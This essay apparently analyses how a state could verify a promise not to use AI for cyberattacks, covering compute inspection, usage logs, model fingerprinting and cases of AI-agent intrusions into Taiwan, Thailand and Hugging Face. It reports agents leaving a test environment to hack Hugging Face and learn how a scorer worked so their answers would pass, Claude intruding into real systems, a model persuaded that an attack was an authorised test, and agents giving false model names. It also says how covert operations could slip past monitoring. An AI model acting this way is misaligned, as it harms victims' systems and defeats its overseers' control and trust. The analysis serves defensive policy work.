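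TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly capable and had few safeguards against hacking. They did not need the best model available. A promise limited to frontier AI would not cover such operations, however much damage they did.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the developers do not report misuse. This criticism is fair if the hackers use a developer's online service, because the company has records it could examine and publish. But if they have downloaded the model, the developer has nothing to report, and a legal duty to publish would not help. The same is true of open-weight models from American or European companies.

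An assuring state that planned to cheat would therefore have good reason to use an open-weight model, preferably one from a rival country. No company could testify about the operation, and any traces of the model would point to the rival.

### What inspectors of AI computing would check

The two states could instead agree in advance to monitor the computers that run AI. Researchers have designed such schemes mainly to enforce limits on how countries develop frontier models and deploy them at scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors first check a state's declared computing, to confirm that its chips did the work it claims and that this work followed the rules. They would then look for undeclared computing in known and hidden data centres.

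Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the recorded work and comparing the outputs. They could also compare a data centre's measured power use with the declared total. They would depend more on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a particular site, but only three include rerunning declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspection feasible now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

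Governments will not let foreign inspectors read their secret files, so several proposals try to check records without revealing them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme in which a data centre would publish hashes of its data, short codes that reveal any later change. The state would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

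One thing still missing is a complete record of what a data centre has done. Without it, a state could publish codes for only its innocent work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips. This would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, and others would judge whether the work was allowed.

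Most of these schemes are poorly suited to detecting covert operations, which may need very little computing. Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for two months comes to 120,000 chip-days. A hacking operation that used 40 chips for 30 days would take 1,200 chip-days, or 1% of that. If a power meter at a data centre with 100,000 chips is accurate to within 1%, it could miss 1,000 chips, far more than the 40 in this example.

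Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small operations could hide in the sensors' margin of error. Whistleblower programmes would also work less well, because few people would need to know about the operation. Security features in the chips and devices that record network traffic might catch small-scale use, but both need more development. Harack and colleagues add that a small amount of use could be enough to create a cyber weapon, so inspectors might have to examine a large share of a model's use.

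In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) is more pessimistic about controls on AI in use. He rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict such use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. But he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

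### Opening the logs after an attack

A restraining state that has suffered an attack has an advantage over an inspector looking for any forbidden use, because it knows roughly what to look for. Suppose the assuring state had agreed to keep usage logs for every advanced model in its data centres, including military ones. After the invented power cut, the restraining state could give an investigating body the addresses of the four substations, the name of the maintenance account and the time of the intrusion. The body could then search the logs for those details in the neutral data centre.

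*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says an agent's log should contain the instructions and data the agent received, the tools it used and their settings, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. For a non-use assurance, the log should also identify the military or intelligence unit that ran the agent.

A match could show that the attacker used AI, whose system it was and which unit was using it, none of which the victim could establish from its own network. But a match would prove little if the logs showed only that someone had studied the relay software. Harack and colleagues point out that a defender and an attacker may ask a model to look for the same flaw, so the assuring state could say that it was protecting its own power grid. It would find it much harder to explain why its agent had logged in to a foreign substation.

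Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data adds only around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. They worry more about the data's sensitivity, and suggest keeping it for a short time, perhaps days, or keeping only a random sample. A few days would be far too short here, because spies often go unnoticed for months.

A random sample might work well because agents make so many requests. If an operation involved 5,000 requests and the data centre kept 1% of all records, an average of 50 of the operation's records would survive. That could be enough to show that the agent had been inside the victim's network, though not to reconstruct everything it did. But an operation that needed only 50 requests would have a 60% chance of leaving nothing in the sample.

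Military users would still object strongly. Their logs would expose targets and methods in many countries, including operations that the promise allows. Even a search that returned only "yes" or "no" could reveal secrets. A restraining state could submit the addresses of all its ministries to find out which ones the assuring state was spying on, then pass the answers to a rival. The neutral data centre would also be an obvious target for hackers. Because of such fears, Harack and colleagues suggest research on inspected data centres in containers, which a military could move to secret locations.

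The parties could make the searches less intrusive. The investigating body might accept a request only after confirming that an intrusion had occurred, and it might limit the number of searches each year. It might also keep the raw results to itself, which would protect secrets better than the OPCW's practice of letting member states read its full reports. If a result was ambiguous, the body could follow Baker and colleagues' advice and ask for an explanation before inspecting particular sites more closely.

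The assuring state might still refuse to open its logs. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. A restraining state that could not prove who caused its power cut could then prove that the assuring state had withheld records it promised to show. A leading power might accept the penalty for refusing if its logs would reveal something worse. And if one of the assuring state's units had run an open-weight model on 40 undeclared chips, the state could open every log it had agreed to keep without revealing the operation.

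## The July 2026 AI-agent intrusion into Taiwan's government

In July 2026, hackers broke into Taiwanese government computer systems using AI models and agent software that anyone can download. No AI developer is known to have had a record of what the hackers did, as Anthropic had for an attack in 2025. But an Israeli security company found the attackers' working files, which described the AI agents' work in detail. The files did not show whether a state was behind the attack.

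### What the archive contained

The company, Dream, published its findings on 12 August. It had found an online archive of 1,395 files that a team of AI agents produced during the operation. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents attacked in 12 waves over about four days, with up to eight working at once. They compromised 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the American security company Tenable, dates the operation to 1–4 July and adds that the agents began at a single government web portal and mapped 21 systems connected to it.

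Dream did not name the victim. The Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, and on 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the agents took the personnel records from the justice ministry.

Some reports claimed more than the evidence supports. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes a passage from Dream's post in which the agents were only scanning these organisations for weaknesses. If a government accused another state of breaking into its nuclear regulator on this evidence, the accusation could easily be rebutted.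 Tenable also says the ministry confirmed Dream's figures for accounts and records, but neither Reuters nor Taiwan's Central News Agency reported any such figures from the ministry.

### Who noticed first

The ministry said its own monitoring units detected the attack in July and that its cyber security institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. The Financial Times reported that Dream detected it first, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Dream says it notified the affected agencies through national emergency response teams. It is unclear whether that warning prompted the alerts or Taiwan had already noticed the intrusion.

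The ministry said that the hackers had used OpenClaw, one of the two agent programs that Dream found in the archive. If Taiwan's investigators worked this out from their own logs, two parties have independently confirmed that the attackers used AI, but if they learned it from Dream, there is still only one source.

If Tenable's dates are right, the alerts began 16 days after the last wave. That is faster than the four months a typical espionage victim takes to notice, but the records were already gone. Agents may leave defenders even less time in future. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials have dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

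### How much the agents did by themselves

Victims usually have to guess from the speed of an attack whether AI was involved, but here the archive showed that it was. It recorded how the system gave each agent its own target or technique, and which findings the agents had confirmed or discarded. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents checked one another's findings and threw out seven false alarms. This makes their notes more reliable than Claude's reports in the 2025 campaign, which sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Someone would still have to check the notes against the logs of the 85 accounts.

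Accounts differed on how autonomous the operation was. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Dream called it "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mixture of manual hacking and help from AI agents. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the system. The attackers had also reportedly persuaded the AI model that the operation was an authorised security test.

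These descriptions differ less than the headlines suggest. People chose whom to attack and why, and the agents decided which systems to try and what to do when an attempt failed. As with the 2025 campaign, a promise that banned only fully autonomous hacking would not have covered this intrusion, and the accused state could have quoted Taiwan's own ministry in its defence.

Autonomy also makes motives harder to infer. Tenable argues that the order of the targets, from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency to energy companies, fits China's known intelligence priorities. But Tenable also says the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. If so, the order may reflect what an AI model rated as a promising next step, which makes it much weaker evidence of what Beijing wanted. The operator's first instructions would be better evidence, but the published accounts do not quote them.

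### A Chinese-speaking operator

According to SecureWorld, the agents wrote their internal status reports in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, and their analysis of the targets in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Dream concluded that the operator probably spoke Chinese, but it did not name a state or a known hacking group. Experts told CNN that a link to China was highly probable, though they could not say whether the people responsible worked for its government.

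Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified Chinese, and an AI agent writes in whatever language its operator requests. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics had to attach a forged record to their malware, but a one-sentence instruction could have made agents write hundreds of files in Chinese. There is no sign that anyone faked the language in Taiwan, and the simplest explanation is still a Chinese-speaking operator, though that description fits more than a billion people.

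Tenable weighed three explanations: a state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and a false flag. It considered a contractor or patriotic hacker most likely, and a state operation almost as likely. To hold China responsible for the acts of a contractor or patriotic hacker, Taiwan would have to show that China had instructed the hackers or controlled what they did. Even a complete archive might not contain evidence of this, because an agent's files record what the operator told the agent, and anyone who hired the operator probably gave their orders somewhere else.

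Taiwan may know more than it has disclosed. The ministry said its investigators had determined the source of the attack, but disclosed only that it was overseas. Taiwan does not usually hesitate to blame China. In January its National Security Bureau reported an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. The ministry may have been protecting an intelligence source, or it may have traced the attack only as far as a rented server. Either way, its restraint should make a later accusation more believable to governments that discount Taiwan's complaints about China.

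### Evidence that one company holds

By the time of Tenable's analysis, only Dream had published a technical and linguistic study of the archive, and no other company had confirmed a link to the Chinese state. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot check the language clue, the number of agents or whether the archive is genuine. Someone who wanted to frame a Chinese-speaking operator could have left a doctored archive online for a security company to find.

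Dream also sells security to governments, so it has an interest in alarming them. Its chief business and strategy officer, Amir Becker, said in the announcement that governments "simply aren't ready" for autonomous AI attacks. Some governments may also be wary of relying on Dream's word because one of its founders, Shalev Hulio, previously co-founded NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. The ministry's statement makes it very likely that the intrusion happened and that AI agents took part, but the evidence for the other details comes mainly from Dream.

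Other companies could check more in a similar case in Mexico. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, describes a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with support from an AI agent. An initial news report on the intrusions closely matched the activity of a group Trend Micro was already tracking. A later, fuller report included indicators of compromise, which Trend Micro used to confirm that it was the same group. This did not identify the hackers, but it meant that a second company had tested the first account.

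A foreign company might hold the best evidence of a breach and withhold it from the restraining state, either because the assuring state is a customer or because the company prefers to keep the material for its own research. The restraining state could reduce this risk by requiring its security contractors to hand over complete copies of anything they find, with a record of how they found it, and to let a neutral investigator see the copies. It could not impose these terms on a company it had not hired.

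### Why skill no longer points to a state

Investigators used to treat an unusually skilful operation as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others could afford enough expert hackers. This reasoning helped narrow the list of suspects for Stuxnet. But sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible for an operation, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

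The company's cases support this. The Russian espionage operation in that report hit more than 20 government and defence organisations. But *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes how individuals and small groups with far fewer resources also ran ambitious operations. Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, used Claude to find more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month. Criminals took more than 2,100 access tokens, which work much like passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A lone activist targeted European political parties using stolen keys to AI models. These cases show what small groups can now do, but Anthropic picked them because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how many groups are running such operations.

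A made-up example shows how much this weakens the old inference. Suppose states carry out half of all intrusions into foreign ministries, and 80% of their intrusions look sophisticated, compared with 5% of everyone else's. A sophisticated-looking intrusion then has a 94% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the two shares to 90% and 60%, that chance falls to 60%. AI might also encourage more private hackers to attack ministries. If that cut the states' share of all intrusions to 30%, the chance would be 39%.

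The Taiwan operation was less sophisticated than its scale suggests. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords, and Becker said that every component of the system was publicly available. But Dream added that making such a system work took careful tuning. Together, these statements fit a good engineer at least as well as an intelligence agency.

Another case from that summer is weaker evidence that individuals can match states. On 30 July Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who had built a similar system. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that he worked from Zhuhai in southern China. Tenable calls his tools comparable to those used against Taiwan, but he did not get similar results. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by a security centre at the University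 of Texas, reports that his agent tried more than 460 targets and compromised none of them autonomously. He broke into his three confirmed victims by hand. Unit 42 thought the agent had come close and would have succeeded against less careful targets.

Shared tools also make attribution harder, because investigators often link intrusions by their methods. Tenable compared the Taiwan operator, the hacker in Zhuhai and a third group that extorted money from database owners. It found that all three had strikingly similar abilities but no known connection, and it thinks the similarity comes from the freely available software they used. An investigator who relied on methods alone could wrongly attribute all three sets of intrusions to one well-organised group.

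By the end of the year these tools were common. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, said that by November it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. The FBI warned that one program, Artex, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Microsoft saw prominent Chinese state-backed groups using Artex too. Google found another program, Cairn, in an intrusion in the US aerospace industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Amazon found Chinese hackers using Cairn against universities in Asia.

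An assuring state that used Artex to break its promise would have little need to plant evidence against a rival, because the state would look like any other user of the program. Investigators would also have less time for each case. Security companies that respond to break-ins told Reuters in late November that they were seeing 30 to 100% more of them than a year earlier. A restraining state that had to hire such a company might wait weeks for help.

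### The notes that agents leave behind

AI agents remove some of the personal traces that have exposed hackers, but they create written records. An agent that works for days has to save its results so that it or another agent can use them later. Human hackers seldom write status reports as they go. The archive in the Taiwan case was probably a more complete account of an intrusion than most victims could reconstruct from their own machines.

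Investigators see these records only if they can reach the attackers' computers. UT Austin RSOC reports that in Zhuhai, the agent accidentally put its own working folder online, where anyone could read the hacker's instructions, target lists and session logs.

Researchers caught another operation while it was still under way. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes 585 files that the researchers found on an unprotected server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July. The operator had switched off the prompts that ask a person to approve dangerous commands. The logs showed the agent searching folders that contained personnel records, but the researchers found no evidence that it had copied anything out. They notified Thailand on 15 July, about three weeks after the activity seems to have begun, and there is no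 sign that the ministry had noticed it before then.

The Thai case also shows that a detailed record may reveal little about a sponsor. The researchers had the operator's scripts, malware and stolen login details, and they knew that the server had earlier controlled ShadowPad, a spying tool that several Chinese groups share. But they had only low-to-medium confidence that the operator was Chinese-speaking or knew the language well, and they did not name a state. Unlike Dream, they published addresses and file signatures that others could check.

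Such searches could give a restraining state useful evidence. They do not need cooperation from an AI developer or the assuring state, and a small agency could run them or pay a company to do so. Hunt.io found 575 exposed result files from the same agent program elsewhere on the internet. Many may belong to ordinary users, because the program is popular and saves its results in the same place whatever the task. Someone would have to read the files to find out, and the operator could delete them at any time.

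Researchers learned of the operations in Thailand and Zhuhai because the files were exposed, and Dream apparently found the Taiwan archive the same way. These cases leave out operators who protected their files, just as Mandiant's averages leave out intruders whom nobody catches. They are therefore not evidence that AI agents usually reveal their operators.

An intelligence service in a leading AI power could avoid many of these mistakes. It could keep its agents' files on a closed network, send commands through disposable servers and have a second team look for leaks. The suspected Chinese espionage group SilkParasite already takes some similar precautions. It changes its servers, encryption and file names from one deployment to the next, as Uren explains, and uses AI to keep up with the extra work. But its malware contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which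 suggested that AI had helped to write it. Bitdefender, the security company that exposed the group, had only medium confidence in the group's link to China.

Other groups with suspected state ties have been more careless. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes a China-aligned group, Earth Krahang, that used AI to improve code for attacking websites. The AI's comments in the code were in Simplified Chinese, and the group had installed a coding assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance on the server that controlled its attacks. Groups like this have faced few consequences for being identified, so they may not try very hard to hide. A state that had promised not to use AI against a particular country would have more to lose, and would presumably give the work to more careful people.

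Even careful people make mistakes if they run enough operations. If each operation had a 2% chance of exposing its agents' files, a state that ran 50 would have a 64% chance of exposing the files from at least one. A service that spied on the restraining state all year would therefore probably expose some files, but one that broke the promise only once, to cut the power during a crisis, would have a 98% chance of keeping its agents' files hidden.

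## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: an attacker unknown even to its developer

Outsiders still do not know who sent AI agents into Taiwan's government. A few days after that attack, agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, and outsiders soon learned where these agents came from. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, nobody had intended this, and the company did not know it had happened. The case is a rare chance to compare what a victim could work out from its evidence with what happened.

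### From intrusion to admission

Hugging Face's records of the attack cover 9 to 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company said it did not know which model had powered the agents, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI saw the announcement and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July in its technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August.

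On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents in a test. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and staff saw no connection between the two. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

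Some accounts make this sequence unclear. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) dates the attack to 21 July, the day of the admission. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI realised that its test was connected to the Hugging Face breach only when it contacted Hugging Face.

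It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server name or how it interpreted it. On its own, the name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim, or that someone wanted to frame OpenAI. The stolen credentials were better evidence because each company had found them separately. Two governments could make the same check without revealing any passwords, by exchanging hashes of the credentials one has lost and those the other has found on its systems. But the suspected government would have to search its own systems first, and OpenAI searched its systems only because of an unrelated alert.

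### What 17,000 events revealed

Hugging Face had much better evidence than most victims. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, and its own AI agents analysed them in hours rather than the days such work usually takes. The logs showed that AI agents had broken in, which credentials they had touched and which systems they had entered. The software running the agents appeared to be based on a security research tool. But Hugging Face could not tell who was running it, or even whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model.

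A fuller reconstruction, with contributions from OpenAI, followed in late July. It covered about 17,600 actions and drew partly on logs the agents had left on an outside computer they had used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a connection to hacking tests, so Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

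Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the reconstruction, thought the agents had not been trying to break anything. He pointed out that they issued every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This supports the idea of an accident, but a careful saboteur might also rehearse before doing damage.

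Hugging Face seems to have been only partly right about the motive. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they concluded the agents already knew how to produce the answers. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as legitimately found. OpenAI's first statement had also said that the models were looking for solutions. Both companies had identified the right test, but outsiders needed the agents' reasoning to find out why the agents had sought information about it.

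A government that found similar logs on a ministry's network would probably suspect a foreign intelligence service, because the logs would show an intruder collecting passwords, moving through internal systems over a weekend and copying private files. Schneier on Security remarks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have caused an international crisis.

### When foreign models refuse to help

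Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models hosted by their providers. It had to send the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they refused "a large part of that work".

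Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, it gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack.

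A restraining state would be in a weaker position because it would have no frontier model of its own. The refusals at Hugging Face were automatic, but an assuring state could also order its companies to cut off a country that was about to accuse it. Even if the victim could use the models, uploading its logs to a company in the assuring state would risk revealing its evidence to the suspect.

An open-weight model avoids both problems, since nobody can withdraw a copy the victim already has. The accused state might object that a rival's model produced a biased analysis. The victim could answer by having human analysts, or a model from another country, check every log entry its accusation relies on.

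Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A non-use assurance should therefore expressly let the restraining state keep such models and enough chips to run them. Analysing logs takes far less computing than training a frontier model, so this need not undermine the limits on AI development. The assuring state could also guarantee approved investigators unrestricted access to its companies' models. That would help against attacks by criminals or third countries, but the restraining state would be unwise to rely on it if it suspected the assuring state.

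### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Researchers are learning to identify AI models from what they write and do, which might help investigators who have no access to a developer's records. Identification is easiest when the investigator can read the model's replies. Using only a model's replies, Sun and colleagues could tell with 97% accuracy which of five companies had made it, partly because the models favoured different words.

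The victim of an attack sees commands and network requests instead of the model's replies. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that the actions a website records can identify the model behind a web-browsing AI agent, even from a short visit. The agent has no direct sign that the website is identifying it. Another study, Trace, identified the model behind an agent from the commands the agent ran on a decoy computer. It was right in 98% of sessions, but it tested only seven models, each from a different family, on one kind of task.

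The closest test to a real investigation is *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers built decoy services that offered attackers something valuable, such as passwords, if they first supplied some information. For example, an agent might have to name its model and write a short note explaining a change to a system. The researchers then compared its writing with samples from known models. On two of the decoys, the agent's answers and this comparison together identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of cases, even though the agent software or the kind of task was new to the comparison method. In a separate experiment, the researchers identified with 92% accuracy which of four agent programs was running the model.

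Without any instruction to do so, the agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, though they gave their true model name at some point in 89%. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be the same retired version of Anthropic's Claude, perhaps because its name is common in the text they learned from. Investigators who believed the first name in the log would have identified the right model in only 76% of runs. An agent could therefore implicate an innocent company even if its operator had not planned a false flag.

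Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a fake name, which made the names unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. An attacker could disguise an open-weight model more thoroughly by retraining it, which can change how it writes as well as the name it gives.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. The writing comparison can only recognise models it has samples of, and outsiders had no samples of the internal prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Because the method picks the closest match on file, it would have identified some other model. Suppose investigators think there is a 40% chance that an attacker used a model they have no samples of. Even if the method is right 90% of the time about the models on file, it has only a 54% chance of identifying the right one.

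Asking an agent for its name does not require samples, so it could in principle expose an unknown model. But an unknown model may give an old name, as many released models did.

Knowing the model would not have been enough to identify the attacker at Hugging Face either. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, so a match with that model would have pointed to OpenAI as the developer, but the attacker could have been any customer. A match with the prototype would have been much stronger evidence, because only OpenAI or someone who had stolen the model could have run it.

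A state giving a non-use assurance could use this by agreeing to run all its advanced models, including military ones, through an investigating body's decoys and letting the body keep samples of their behaviour. If the body later matched an attack to a secret military model, the state would struggle to blame anyone else. The state could still cheat by hiding a model, or by retraining one after the body took its samples, so the lack of a match would not clear it.

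### Denials that are sincere and wrong

If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was the attacker, OpenAI's staff would presumably have said no and believed it. The company had already missed some warnings. On 27 June its investigators linked suspicious activity inside its research network to the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It shut the system down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

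Officials in a foreign ministry would know even less than OpenAI's security staff did. If the restraining state accused their country, they would ask the military or the laboratory concerned and pass on whatever they were told, so the restraining state could learn little from how sincere they sounded.

Anthropic's experience shows that a developer may need several searches to learn what its models have done. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases since April in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the tests had internet access by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

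The first review had missed some records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. But by September, Anthropic thought that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and said the company had relied too heavily on what the model claimed to believe.

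A denial should therefore count for little unless the assuring state describes the search behind it. The state could say which laboratories and military units it had checked, which dates the records covered, and what was missing. An outside investigator could then look for gaps like the one in Anthropic's first review.

A state that promises not to "use" AI against another country could argue that it had not used an agent that escaped from a test. The 2015 US–China pledge left a similar gap by covering only what each government "knowingly" supported. Each state could close this gap by promising that AI systems under its control will not attack the other, whether or not anyone gave an order. Because the rules of state responsibility treat private companies differently from state organs, the promise should also name commercial laboratories.

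But if the parties treat accidents leniently, a state could attack on purpose and then claim that a test had gone wrong. The instructions given to the agents would be crucial evidence, and Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report did not include them. The transcripts that METR and Redwood examined support OpenAI's explanation, since they show agents focused on a test score. A government that claimed an accident should have to show investigators the instructions and the agents' reasoning, and explain why the test could reach the victim's network.

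### Owning up and paying for the damage

Admitting an accident can expose a developer to lawsuits and financial penalties. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company was responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). On 16 November California also sued, seeking financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other leading developers shared.

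Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, so it isn't simply punishing honesty. And OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face had the name of its server. Anthropic had more choice, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. It told them anyway, but began searching only after OpenAI's admission had drawn attention to the problem. Nobody knows how many developers found an intrusion and kept quiet.

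The same incentives would apply to a state. Suppose it would lose 10 units of money and reputation by admitting an accidental breach, and 40 if it were caught hiding one. It would do better to stay silent if the chance of discovery was below 25%. If the agreement reduced the loss from a prompt admission to 3 units, it would do better to stay silent only if that chance was below 7.5%.

Governments have accepted duties like this for other dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. That September, states agreed on a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered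 radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

If the agreement required compensation regardless of intent, the restraining state would not have to prove a motive, but it would still have to show whose agents caused the damage. Hugging Face could not do that without OpenAI's help. Liability could also give the assuring state another reason not to search its records. The agreement should therefore require the assuring state to search them within a few days whenever the restraining state reports an intrusion, and treat failure to search as a breach in itself.

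The speed of the admission might matter more than the money. Hugging Face spent four days after its announcement without knowing who had attacked it, and a government in that position might have retaliated against the wrong country. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A restraining state would have less reason to be so trusting, but it would be more likely to believe that a breach was an accident if it was told before it found the evidence itself.

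The assuring state's armed forces would probably ask for an exemption, and could cite as precedent the 1986 convention, which does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A restraining state should resist this, because military hacking agents may practise on copies of that state's power grid, and an agent that escaped would already have information about what to attack.

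## What a promise is worth when breaches are only sometimes proved

A restraining state that could prove only some breaches might still deter them if the assuring state would lose enough each time a breach was proved. A simple model shows roughly what share of breaches the restraining state would need to prove.

### Keeping the promise or cheating

Suppose the assuring state gains v in every year that the restraining state stays out of frontier AI, because it has one fewer competitor. If it breaks its promise, it gains an extra g once, perhaps from stealing secrets or causing a blackout at a useful moment. The restraining state proves a breach with probability p and then restarts its AI programme, which ends the bargain. Even if the assuring state keeps its promise, a false finding against it ends the bargain with probability q. Once the bargain ends, the assuring state gains nothing more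 from it. Governments also care more about the present than the future, so a benefit next year counts only δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

Let V be the value today of a bargain that the assuring state always honours. V consists of this year's v plus next year's V, discounted by δ and multiplied by the chance, 1 − q, that the bargain survives:

V = v + δ(1 − q)V, so V = v / (1 − δ(1 − q))

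A state that cheats this year and behaves afterwards gets v + g + δ(1 − p)V. It does at least as well by keeping the promise if g is no larger than what it expects to lose by cheating:

g ≤ δ(p − q)V = δ(p − q)v / (1 − δ(1 − q))

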